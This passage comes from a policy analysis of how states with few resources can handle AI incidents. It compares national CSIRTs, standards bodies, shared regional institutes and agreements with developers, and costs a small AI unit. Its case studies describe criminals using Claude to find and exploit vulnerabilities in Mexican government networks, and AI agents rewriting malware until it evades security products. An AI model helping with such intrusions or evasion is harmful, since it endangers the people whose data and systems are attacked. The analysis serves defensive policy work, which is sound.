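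Each step is plausible, but hardly any research isolates the effect of lacking an institute. Comparing the harm done in countries with and without one would mostly measure the effect of wealth on computer security, because all six countries on the strict list are rich. Countries with an institute probably also notice and report more incidents, which could make them look worse off than they are. A fairer study would follow countries of similar wealth, such as Germany and Italy, for several years, but the institutes are too new for that. The evidence so far consists of surveys of what governments do and say, plus a few individual cases in which an institute might have changed the outcome.

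### What the surveys measured

The most quoted figure, that 26.8 per cent of African states showed concrete activity on AI safety, means 11 countries out of 41. Segun and colleagues took the figure from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers looked for evidence on 19 subjects in 138 countries. Africa had the lowest average score on the subject "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability".

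The index's researchers counted a country as active if they found a government framework, a government action, or an initiative from outside government. A single university project could be enough, but 30 of the 41 countries didn't meet even this low threshold. Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds of evidence, which included a passage in its Digital Masterplan calling for a future national AI plan that would ensure safety.

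The index's researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, the month in which Britain set up the first institute. The figure therefore leaves out South Africa's 2024 draft AI policy framework, which has a section on safety and security. It shows that few African governments had started work on AI safety by 2023, but not how the lack of an institute affected them, because almost every country lacked one at the time.

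More recently, in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read in full 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They graded how much weight each document gave to development and to safety. All 13 national strategies gave development a high weight, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's gave safety a high weight. The strategies of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia gave safety a low weight.

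Governments that discussed AI risks mostly talked about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, which existing regulators and police forces can at least recognise. They said little in their strategies or speeches about the dangers that institutes were set up to study, such as those from increasingly capable frontier models.

This study measures what governments say in public, which is a poor guide to what they could do in an emergency. A grade can also depend on the document. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its speeches scored low. Iluobe and Selvan suspect that the safety language in the strategies exceeds what governments have the capacity to carry out. But a CSIRT can handle incidents well in a country whose president never mentions AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan also point out that most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample covers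 the most active ones.

CSIRTs are far more common than institutes. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted about 140 countries with an active national team in 2024, which leaves roughly a quarter of countries without one. Segun and colleagues report that 39 of Africa's 54 countries have a law on cybersecurity or cybercrime, and 36 have one on data protection. Many lower-capacity states therefore already have somebody responsible for attacks on computers and a legal basis for that work. But the number of teams is a poor measure of their quality, since two people with a shared inbox may count the same as a centre that works around the clock.

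### Reading a technical warning

Thailand has no institute, but its national CSIRT passed on a warning about AI-assisted hacking within about a week. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), dated 4 March, summarised a security company's report on the theft of Mexican government data. A state without an institute can therefore still have people who understand technical warnings.

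CSIRTs read most warnings of this kind as part of their ordinary work. Anthropic's September report on how criminals and governments misused its Claude models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists internet addresses and malicious programs that attackers used. A CSIRT can add these to its filters without knowing how a language model works.

A warning about what a model can do is harder to use than one that gives the CSIRT an address to block. When Britain's institute reports that an open-weight model took over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, someone has to judge whether the state's own networks resemble the simulated one, and whether the tax office can replace its oldest equipment before criminals start using the model. That person then has to persuade the finance ministry, which has other plans for the money, to fund the replacement. A good network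 engineer could probably make the technical judgement after a few days of reading, but might have less success with the ministry, where an institute's name and its access to the prime minister would help.

Checking a warning about an AI model can require testing the model, which takes computing power. Segun and colleagues cite estimates that Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers and 2 per cent of its data centres. They argue that this shortage makes it difficult for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models, a large part of an institute's work. Renting a server would ease the problem for open-weight models but not for closed ones.

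Thailand's notice shows that a CSIRT can relay a report about an attack that has already happened. We can only infer whether such teams also act on forecasts. The best evidence would be a record of which CSIRTs changed their advice after the Five Eyes warning in June and what the organisations they serve then did.

### Who hears from the developer

The argument that developers need someone to contact sounds convincing because they know things about attacks that governments don't. Several cases in Anthropic's report concern African countries without an institute, which allows a partial test of that argument.

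In Kenya, someone used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, telling it to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The same person used the same method to advertise shops. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, though it thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition.

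After OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, Anthropic investigated and removed the account. It placed the campaign in the lowest of six categories of reach because the posts spread only among fake accounts and local influencers. Two American companies had dealt with the problem, and an institute in Nairobi could have added little. In describing the case, Anthropic doesn't mention telling the Kenyan authorities, but it may have done so, since it says it generally shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

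Other cases in the report raise an awkward question about whom a developer should tell.

| Country | What Anthropic found | Who was behind it | Would a government contact have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Political posts disguised as public opinion | An unidentified local actor | Little, since the posts reached almost nobody |
| Central African Republic | Daily propaganda for a radio station in Bangui | A Russian state-aligned coordinator | Doubtful, since most of it favoured the government |
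| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 318 articles on a network of fake news sites | A French advertising agency | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Mali | Software for intercepting messages on every mobile network | A consultant to the national security authorities | No, since the authorities were the client |
| An unnamed North African country | Theft of identity and company records | A Russian espionage group | Yes, if the call came quickly |

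The case for a contact point depends on the government being the victim or being willing to protect the victims. In Mali, the government's security authorities were the customer. A call from Anthropic to an official in Bamako would have warned the people building the system, and an institute that reported to the prime minister would have been no more able to help the targets. In the Central African Republic, Anthropic got its first tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group. For political abuse of this kind, independent researchers and journalists may be more useful contacts than any public body.

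The North African theft fits the argument much better. The Russian group stole passwords for a government technology authority's remote-access system and used them to take over its central account server. It then copied more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of more than half a million companies. The authority urgently needed to know which accounts the attackers controlled, but a CSIRT could have used that information at least as well as an AI institute.

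A state without an institute can also establish a formal relationship with a developer. Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on cooperation in responsible AI, research and applications, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* on 25 September, days after the threat report named the country. A framework for cooperation is weaker than a promise to report incidents by a deadline. Kenya is also an unusual case. It belongs to the international network and has one of Africa's larger technology sectors, so a developer has more reason to sign an agreement with it than with Malawi.

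Australia had an institute, yet OpenAI took 83 days to report the Medicare breach. This is the main evidence that an institute does not secure early notice. A state without one would probably have waited about as long. A small state might also lack the influence to get an apology or bring an OpenAI executive before its lawmakers, but that would depend more on the size of its market than on whether it has an institute.

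### The theft of Mexican government data

Mexico provides a harder test because the damage was apparently large and the government had no institute to help. In late February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into federal and state agencies. The attacks began in December and continued for about a month. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records, civil registry files and government employees' passwords. (Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the larger figure must count records rather than taxpayers.)

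Claude found weaknesses in the networks, wrote programs to exploit them and ran thousands of commands. When Claude got stuck, the hacker asked ChatGPT for help, for instance with moving from one machine to another. Gambit found evidence that the attack had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities.

Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated Gambit's findings, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts but said its models had refused to help. The scale of the theft is less certain because the figures come from Gambit, which announced $61 million in funding on the same day. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach. The state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems and said the attack affected only federal networks. The tax authority made no immediate comment.

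Accounts differ even on the basic facts. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* lists nine agencies and says the campaign lasted until mid-February. ThaiCERT lists at least ten, including a financial institution.

#### Did anyone need to know that AI was involved?

Gambit's researchers discovered the theft while searching the open internet for traces of recent attacks. They found publicly accessible material, including long conversations between the hacker and Claude. If the hacker had been more careful, the victims might never have learned that a model was involved. An institute that tests models doesn't normally search the internet for such material, so a Mexican institute would probably have missed it.

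Investigators inside an agency would have seen what looked like a much more ordinary intrusion. A document published by TV Azteca, a Mexican broadcaster, describes a leak from federal, state and party systems in the same period. The national digital agency acknowledged that the intruders had got in partly with valid usernames and passwords, which it then disabled. The document also attributes the leak to systems more than 20 years old and to private contractors who neglected maintenance and patching. The document may concern a different incident from Gambit's, but it shows that a victim's records may contain little evidence of AI use.

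The immediate repairs are largely the same whether or not the hacker used AI, because an agency has to cancel the stolen passwords and fix the vulnerabilities. Knowing that a model was involved helps mainly because responders can ask the company that runs it for information. Anthropic could see what the hacker had told Claude to do, so it could have told the agencies which systems to check first. To get that help, a CSIRT has to suspect AI early and know how to reach the company, and an institute could help with both.

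The cause also matters if the attacker uses AI to adapt. The Russian group in Anthropic's report had AI agents that tested its malicious software against security products and, if a product detected it, rewrote and retested it until it passed. A CSIRT that blocked the first version and closed the case would have stopped the group only briefly. Somebody who knew how the group worked would have advised the victim to look for unusual behaviour on the network instead of a particular program.

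#### Was the response slower?

AI has made delay more damaging. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used one stolen developer's token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a government needs a week to decide which agency is in charge, the attackers will usually have taken the data by then.

There is no public timeline of when each Mexican agency noticed the intruder and when it shut the intruder out, so any claim that the lack of an institute slowed containment is a guess. Officials said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but it is unclear whether they meant these attacks.

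Organisations in countries with institutes lost data in similar ways. The criminals in Anthropic's report compromised a French retail chain, and a French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that European campaigns use. France already had an institute, INESIA, at the time. The comparison is rough because these victims were private organisations and the Mexican ones were public, but it gives no reason to think that an institute makes it much harder to steal data from a country's networks.

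### Faults in systems already in use

The argument about recognising an AI cause is much stronger for malfunctions than for hacking. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reviews ten years of work by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that uses vital signs to warn hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021.

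The auditors analysed 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right 67.9 per cent of the time for men and 39.3 per cent of the time for women. The system also missed deterioration in women in that age group at 1.43 times the comparison group's rate, above the auditors' limit of 1.25.

A nurse who sees one young woman deteriorate without a warning will naturally blame the illness. The fault shows up only when someone with access to thousands of records compares groups. If nobody in the country has the skill and authority to do that, the fault can harm people for years without anyone reporting an incident. A CSIRT wouldn't look for it either, because no hacker is involved.

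However, an AI security institute might not look for it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that such bodies monitor frontier models for dangers like biological weapons and loss of control, but neglect the systems that already decide who gets welfare or a hospital bed, and have no tools to govern them. They found records of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

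They overstate the point somewhat. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems as people use them, and the British institute has studied people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The critics also have a professional interest in more auditing, since Galdon Clavell based her case on Eticas's work and is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. But the objection is largely right, because a Latin American state that copied the British institute would learn a good deal about future hacking threats but very little about a welfare algorithm it already runs.

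An institute can do both jobs if its government gives it a broader remit, though that would stretch a small team. Many lower-capacity states may do better to have their first few staff check public systems, because those systems affect citizens now and foreign institutes won't check them.

### Keeping a record

The OECD's international incident monitor has an entry on the Mexican theft, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), with a summary written by AI. It dates the theft to December and January, which fits Gambit's first account better than the later one. The entry may help a researcher count such attacks, but an official in Mexico City preparing for the next one would need to know who noticed the intruder, which defences failed and how long each agency took to respond, and only the Mexican agencies can supply that information.

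Records of AI incidents have to begin with whoever runs the system. Eticas assessed an AI platform that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The platform's developers had worked hard on accuracy and had people review sensitive answers, but they had no procedure for AI incidents. It was also unclear who was responsible for mistakes, because several organisations supplied the data, models and services. A farmer who loses a crop after following bad advice may have nobody to complain to, in which case a national institute would have no complaint to count.

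A state can also have good records and keep them secret. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a system in an unnamed Latin American country that scored 3.9 million children for risk every month. The model predicted whether the authorities would place a child in a protection programme away from the family, although its developers described it as a way to find children whose rights were in danger. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the developers chose placement as the target because it was the easiest to predict.

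The system's headline score of 0.94 measures how well the model ranks children who were later separated from their families above those who weren't, not the percentage of its predictions that were correct. Separation was rare, affecting about three children in 1,000. The system raised an alert for the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores, which caught 73 per cent of those who were separated. In a typical group of 1,000 children, it would flag 50, of whom about two would later be separated, and miss about one other child who would be. Some of the other 48 flagged children may well have needed help, but a caseworker couldn't tell that from the 0.94 score.

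The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume that the system is still running. The country had found people able to examine the model and had their findings in writing, but it had no duty to publish them. An institute would not automatically have that duty either.

Argentina got a public record through the courts. Two civil-society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged Buenos Aires' facial recognition system, which the law allowed the city to use only to look for fugitives. In 2022, experts working under a court order found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. The judge had the power to order an examination, which a voluntary institute would have lacked, but a court usually acts only after somebody has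 suffered harm and found a lawyer.

### Whether the CSIRT should come first

If a state can afford only one improvement, a better CSIRT may do more good than a new institute. Anthropic says none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing, as they did before AI. AI made the attacks faster and cheaper, but the defences against them are mostly familiar.

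South Africa shows that even a relatively strong state can have much basic work left to do. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) reports that the government promised a Cybersecurity Co-ordination Centre about ten years ago and still hasn't set it up. Banks and government branches may exchange information about threats informally, but systematic sharing is slow. Warnings from an AI institute in Pretoria would have to travel through the same informal contacts, so they would first reach people who already had those contacts.

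The same analysis repeats an Interpol warning that 55 per cent of reported cybercrime in Africa was "AI-enabled". If that is roughly right, African CSIRTs already deal with AI every day, and giving them more staff is a way to prepare for AI threats. The exact figure is uncertain because, as the Mexican case shows, it is hard for a victim to tell that an attacker used a model. Counting every phishing email polished by a chatbot would also give a much higher number than counting only attacks a model carried out.

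Putting the CSIRT first has two drawbacks. First, a CSIRT that knows only about past attacks will keep setting its priorities by them, and the months between a closed model's release and that of an equivalent open one are useful only to someone who follows the tests. Second, hospitals, welfare offices and election bodies have no one to consult about AI faults and abuse that involve no break-in. Both problems call for some AI expertise, but a few people may be enough, and they could work inside the CSIRT.

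Much of the debate about lower-capacity states concerns their access to the best models. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) connects access with institutional capacity. This matters because a government with access to Claude Mythos but nobody who can design a test would learn little more from it than an ordinary customer does. People who can design these tests are hard to find.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that the shortage of people is fundamentally a lack of funding, because "capacity follows funded demand". Eticas's experience partly supports them. With money from Germany's development agency, Eticas assessed 13 AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. In each, it found problems that the developers could fix. Local experts took part, and the method is public, so each new assessment should cost less than the last.

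But those were short, planned assessments of systems whose developers wanted help. During an incident, a government has no time to hire a foreign team and agree on terms, and the local people who might have learned to do the work can earn more at a bank or abroad. Funding for a single project does little to keep them. A state that wants staff ready to respond to incidents has to keep paying them between incidents.

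## How a state with few resources can obtain these functions

The cheapest way for a state with few resources to keep AI specialists between incidents is to employ them in an existing organisation. It can put a small AI unit in its CSIRT or ask its standards authority to check AI systems. It can also share an institute with its neighbours, rely on a richer country's institute, or sign an agreement with a developer. Most of these arrangements are new or only planned, so the costs and times below are rough estimates.

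| Arrangement | Cost to the state | Time to start | Independence | Functions it could supply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit inside the CSIRT | A few hundred thousand dollars a year | Months | Free of companies, but under a ministry or security agency | Monitoring, help with incidents, basic testing | Germany, which began with staff of existing agencies |
| Standards or certification body | Moderate, with some income from fees | One to three years | Weaker if it also promotes AI | Testing of systems in local use | Eswatini: launched, laboratory only proposed |
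| Shared regional institute | Low for each member | Several years | Depends on donors and members | Testing, monitoring, international exchange | African AI Safety Institute: proposed |
| Partnership with a foreign institute | Very low | Months | Depends on another government | International exchange, some testing | Kenya: in talks with Australia and Britain |
| Agreement with a developer | Very low | Months | Poor | Access and early notice, if the developer agrees | Kenya: framework signed, no money attached |

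### An AI unit inside the CSIRT

A CSIRT already has secure computers, people who take calls about attacks, and the phone numbers of the hospitals and banks it protects. An AI unit could start work there within months, because the government would have to hire a few people and change some instructions but would probably not need a new law. Germany similarly started its institute with staff from two existing agencies. Both agencies are far larger than a typical CSIRT, though, and no lower-capacity state seems to have such a unit yet.

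The main difficulty is that many CSIRTs are already short of people. If ransomware shuts down the tax office, the head of the CSIRT will rightly call in anyone who can read a server log, including the AI staff, and testing and monitoring will stop for weeks. If this happens every other month, the government has in effect just hired more incident responders. A written rule could protect part of the unit, for instance by letting the CSIRT borrow three of its five members but never the two who run the tests.

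A CSIRT also usually answers to a ministry or a security agency, so people who suspect the government of misusing AI have little reason to report it there.

### Checking AI systems through a standards body

Most countries have a standards authority that certifies goods such as food and cement, and Eswatini wants its authority to certify AI too. On 27 October 2026 the Eswatini Standards Authority launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence with AICE Africa, a Kenyan AI research organisation, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The authority provides leadership and knowledge of standards, and AICE provides technical work and training.

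The centre is at a very early stage and will begin by modernising the authority's own operations, including an AI platform for handling inspections and certificates. The laboratory that would test AI systems in local languages and conditions is only a proposal. The centre cannot start certification until it has qualified staff, validated methods and accreditation, so the first certificate may be years away.

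A government might also learn less from a certificate than it expects. The centre plans to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor who applies it checks whether a hospital has someone responsible for its AI system and a procedure for handling mistakes, but doesn't measure how often the system misses a dying patient or test whether a chatbot will help someone write an exploit.

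In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias nevertheless recommends starting with such checks where technical testing is too difficult. Her policy brief for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America and East and Southeast Asia. She proposes that a government decide which AI risks matter most at home, choose methods that suit them, train people, set criteria, and cooperate with other countries. Checking procedures is sensible for AI systems already in public use. Even a simple audit could have found that the farming service in Kenya and Bihar had no procedure for incidents. But a government could not learn of a new AI model with hacking capabilities by auditing procedures.

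One of Dias's interviewees said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the funds and staff to take on AI. Another said that the companies paying for such checks are mostly those with foreign clients, who need to satisfy rules such as the EU AI Act. A local firm selling a scoring system to a local welfare office doesn't have that reason to pay.

Brazil's proposed AI law would create more demand by requiring risk and impact assessments for different kinds of AI system. It would also let regulators accredit private assessors, so the state would not have to employ every tester. This approach would suit a country with a large market better than Eswatini, which has about 1.2 million people and could support few competing assessors.

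The Eswatini centre could also face a conflict of interest, because it is supposed to help firms and public bodies adopt AI and may later certify the systems they adopt. AICE, which will help run the centre, is helping the authority use AI in its own work. The simplest safeguard would be a rule that nobody who advised on a system may certify it.

### Sharing an institute with other countries

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Sharing this work makes particular sense for a language spoken in several countries, such as Kiswahili, because one team could test a model's safeguards in it once and send the result to all of them. If an institute cost $5 million a year and the African Union's 55 members split the cost equally, each would pay about $91,000.

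The proposal dates from 2025, and there is no public sign that the institute has a host country or a budget. The plan also includes policies focused on the people AI could hurt most economically, public education about AI, and an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security. The forum would be the easiest part to start, but because it would meet only once a year, it could not give timely warnings about models released between meetings.

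A regional institute would also lack authority in an emergency. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding agreement later. Under such guidance, a regional institute could tell a power company in Lusaka that attackers were using a new model, but it couldn't order the company to disconnect a server or hand over its logs. Each member would still need someone in the country to receive the warning and act on it.

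A project launched in Accra on 17 June 2026 could help with that coordination. The Kofi Annan International Peacekeeping Training Centre runs it with the UN Development Programme, and Japan funds it, according to allAfrica's *Kaiptc Launches Continental Ai Cyber Security Project* (2026). It aims to strengthen institutions and align policy on AI and cybersecurity among members of the African Union's Peace and Security Council, a rotating group of 15 states. So far it has a steering committee. Its announced aims do not include testing models or responding to incidents, and its future depends on a Japanese aid budget.

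Small island states have the strongest reason to pool resources, since a country like Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, is unlikely to have five AI specialists to hire. Pacific states set up a shared computer emergency team, PacCERT, in the early 2010s, but it closed within a few years for lack of money. They now cooperate through a looser network of national cyber officials, which Australia supports. Adding an AI specialist to that network would be a more realistic start than creating a Pacific AI institute.

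Southeast Asia has got further because Singapore, a rich member of the region, does much of the work. Dias describes a benchmark built in Singapore that covers several of the region's languages, and an exercise in which people from across the Asia-Pacific tried to make models misbehave. The members of ASEAN, the regional association, have also agreed on a guide to AI governance that includes a risk assessment template. Laos or Cambodia can use all this without founding an institution. But Singapore chooses what to test, and the guide gives nobody the power to act in an emergency.

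#### Bargaining as a group

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) extends the case for pooling from testing to bargaining and crisis response. It considers two strategies for "middle powers", meaning countries with some influence but no leading AI developers. These countries can align with the United States or China, perhaps by offering a company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access to its models, or they can coordinate with one another.

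In June, the think tank accepted that alignment has merit, because the next leap in hacking ability will probably come from one of those two countries, but argued that an ally has no guarantee of access in a crisis. Washington's request in September to keep new models from Britain's testers supports that argument well.

Countries would coordinate through the international network, sharing threat information and supporting cross-border response teams. They would also negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, relying on the companies' need for customer trust and a stable market. For emergencies, they would agree on private channels in places such as Switzerland, Singapore or Britain.

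Bargaining as a bloc could help poor states a good deal if large ones joined. Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, so a single briefing could inform many governments. However, most of the board's members come from large economies. A company would lose little by refusing a bloc made up only of small markets, and a large country may not want to use its influence to get a briefing for Malawi. The international network is small and, as Chatham House concedes, was not designed for political action.

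### Help from a foreign institute

Kenya first tried to get this kind of help in 2024. That April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced US-Kenya cooperation agreement on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Upskilling*, its digital ministry and the US Department of Commerce announced a declaration to cooperate on AI safety, research and standards, with support from initiatives such as the US AI Safety Institute. Fourteen months later the US government changed the institute's name and priorities. Kenya had no say in the change, and it is unclear how much support it ever received.

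Kenya is now looking for more partners. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the country was working with Australia, Britain and others on an AI safety declaration. Kenya's wider safety effort focuses particularly on protecting children, where foreign help could be useful because abusers and the platforms they use often operate from other countries. Such help would do less to prepare a Kenyan hospital for new hacking models.

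Much of what a foreign institute can offer is already free. Britain's institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar tool called Project Moonshot. An agreement with an institute can add a named person to call. During an incident, a broad declaration on cooperation would be less useful than a promise that the British duty officer will say within one working day whether a given model could have carried out the attack.

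Non-profits can also train officials. Dias reports that in Indonesia, AI Safety Asia ran a two-day course for directorate-level officials and a four-day course for senior managers who carry out AI policy, with sessions on the risks of frontier models. The courses are too short to teach officials how to test a model, but those who have taken one are more likely to know when to ask someone who can.

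### Agreements with developers

Kenya signed its declaration with Anthropic in New York on 22 September 2026. It covers training, research, public-sector uses of AI, safety and evaluation, and applications in health and education, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, the top official in the foreign ministry, signed for Kenya, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, signed for Anthropic. Kenya was again dealing with someone who knows what an institute does, but she now represented a company that such institutes test.

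The declaration is a framework under which individual ministries can agree on programmes with Anthropic. It applies Kenyan law, including data protection and cybersecurity rules, to any government data those programmes use. Neither the declaration nor another cooperation agreement that Kenya signed in New York the day before comes with money (Diarra, 2026, *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet*). The most useful programme for security, which would probably cost little, would be a promise by Anthropic to tell a named Kenyan office within a fixed time when it finds somebody using Claude against Kenyan targets.

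Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic shows more clearly how a state can come to depend on a developer. Anthropic says the three-year memorandum brings its AI into health, education and the public sector, and that it will support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer. In Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future or its dependence*, the law professor Anupam Chander welcomed the access to new models but warned Rwanda to make sure that Anthropic doesn't misuse its data. Dependence could also weaken oversight, because a government whose clinics rely on Claude will find it awkward to announce that Claude gives unsafe medical advice in Kinyarwanda.

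Australia got different terms in its memorandum with Anthropic, which includes joint safety evaluations with the Australian institute and information about what the company's models can do, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*. Australia's wealth and its alliance with the United States may explain part of the difference, but a joint evaluation also needs testers on both sides, and Australia had an institute to supply them. A state with even two competent testers could ask for similar terms.

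### Nigeria's AI Trust

Nigeria is planning a National AI Trust that fits none of the five arrangements. Its cabinet approved the Trust in February 2025, and the government was still deliberating over it in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust*. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025) describes a planned body of ten AI experts and two ministers who will raise resources, provide oversight and guide AI development.

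The government held design meetings in London in June, Lagos in July and Abuja in August. *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust*, by the Nigerian innovation organisation CcHUB, lists their subjects as what the Trust should achieve, how it could last in law, how it could be financially independent and how to choose its members fairly. These basic questions were still open 18 months after the cabinet's approval. CcHUB leads the research and design, with funding from the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity.

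Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, said that Nigeria's AI Trust would outlast the present government if it could "demonstrate impact and show its value" (Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, *Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision at Warwick Business School*). A statute and a protected budget would be a safer basis for its survival. CcHUB calls the Trust independent, but two of its 12 members would be ministers whose departments promote technology. Its published mandate does not include testing models or handling incidents, so Nigeria would also need a technical team for those functions.

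### A unit of five people

Suppose a country's CSIRT answers calls day and night, and the government agrees to pay for five more people to work there on AI. The details and costs below are illustrative.

In a five-person unit, one person leads, briefs ministers and deals with AI companies. Two engineers run tests. An incident analyst works beside the CSIRT's duty team and joins any case that may involve AI. A statistician checks AI systems in hospitals and welfare offices. The unit is too small to answer calls around the clock, because staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even before sickness and holidays. The CSIRT's duty desk therefore takes the calls and alerts the analyst at any hour when a report mentions an AI model.

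The unit's first job is its contact list, which costs almost nothing and could save days in an emergency.

| Contact | What the unit needs from them |
|---|---|
| Security teams at American and Chinese AI developers | Early notice of misuse, a way to have an agent stopped, preservation of logs |
| Cloud companies | Help with attacks that run on rented servers |
| Britain's and Singapore's institutes | An opinion on whether a given model could have carried out an attack |
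| CSIRTs in neighbouring countries | News of similar attacks |
| Hospitals, banks, mobile-money firms and the election commission | Reports of incidents, and someone to act on a warning |
| Police, prosecutors and the data protection authority | Legal requests for evidence and advice on personal data |
| Local universities, journalists and campaign groups | Language skills, and reports that victims won't take to a government |

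The list should include lawyers because a developer may not be free to share everything it knows. Dias warns that the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act stops American companies from giving people's private communications to foreign authorities unless the two governments have a suitable legal agreement. If the Act covers an attacker's conversations with a chatbot, a CSIRT could wait months for them. The unit should find out in advance what a company can share without a formal request, such as the addresses of the systems under attack.

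In its first three months, the unit could publish a contact address for developers, write a one-page incident form and tell every agency to forward reports that involve AI. It would then brief ministers every quarter on what the British and American tests imply for the country's networks, including an estimate of when criminals could have each new skill. By the end of the year, it could have run one emergency exercise, tested three open-weight models on local scams in two languages, and listed the AI systems that make important public decisions. The statistician might have had time to examine one of those systems thoroughly.

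The language tests would take longer than one might expect. Dias describes how evaluators adapting an American bias test to India had to check the questions by hand, have people judge whether they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and develop new measures before they could run the test. The Indian group Tattle Civic Tech brought together social workers, journalists, researchers and people from affected communities, who produced just over 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate speech and sex-related crimes. A new unit should probably aim for one or two hundred prompts.

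#### What it might cost

The computing prices below come from Dias, who puts the monthly rent for AI chips on Google's cloud at about $500 for the weakest and $64,000 for the most powerful. She also cites a large Stanford University study of 30 models, whose researchers spent $38,001 on access to the closed models. The staff costs are assumptions because pay differs greatly between countries, so each government should replace them with its own figures.

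| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five staff | $100,000 | $300,000 | Assumed full cost of $20,000–60,000 each |
| Basic cloud chip, all year | $6,000 | $6,000 | $500 a month |
| Most powerful cloud chips | $64,000 | $192,000 | One or three months at $64,000 |
| Access to closed models | $4,000 | $38,000 | About a tenth of Stanford's bill, or all of it |
| Travel, training and on-call pay | $25,000 | $75,000 | Assumed |
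| **Total for the first year** | **$199,000** | **$611,000** | |

Even the higher total is less than 1 per cent of the British institute's 2025 allocation, which Dias puts at $65 million, and under a third of the roughly $2 million that India first set aside for AI trust and safety. Pay is the most uncertain item, since a salary of $20,000 won't keep an engineer who could earn $100,000 elsewhere.

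If the unit keeps its tests narrow, computing power will limit it less than staff time. The Stanford researchers used about 19,500 hours of chip time to test the open models. A server with eight similar chips would have to run continuously for more than 100 days to match that, which is longer than the three months in the higher budget. Testing three models on a few hundred prompts would take only a small fraction of that time.

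A finance ministry will want to know whether a unit is worth its cost. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) estimates that the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica cost its economy about 2.4 per cent of annual GDP, or roughly $1.7 billion. If such an attack came once in 20 years, the average loss would be about $83 million a year, and a $611,000 unit would pay for itself by preventing less than 1 per cent of it. The estimate is shaky, however, because the same commentary equates $4.12 billion with 10 per cent of African GDP, when it is well under 1 per cent. The attack was also ordinary ransomware from before ChatGPT, so better backups might have prevented more of the damage than an AI unit could.

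#### What the unit could not do

The unit would have no access to models before deployment, and with two engineers it would have little to offer a developer in return. It couldn't build its own cyber ranges or study whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, which takes specialists, secure facilities and secret knowledge.

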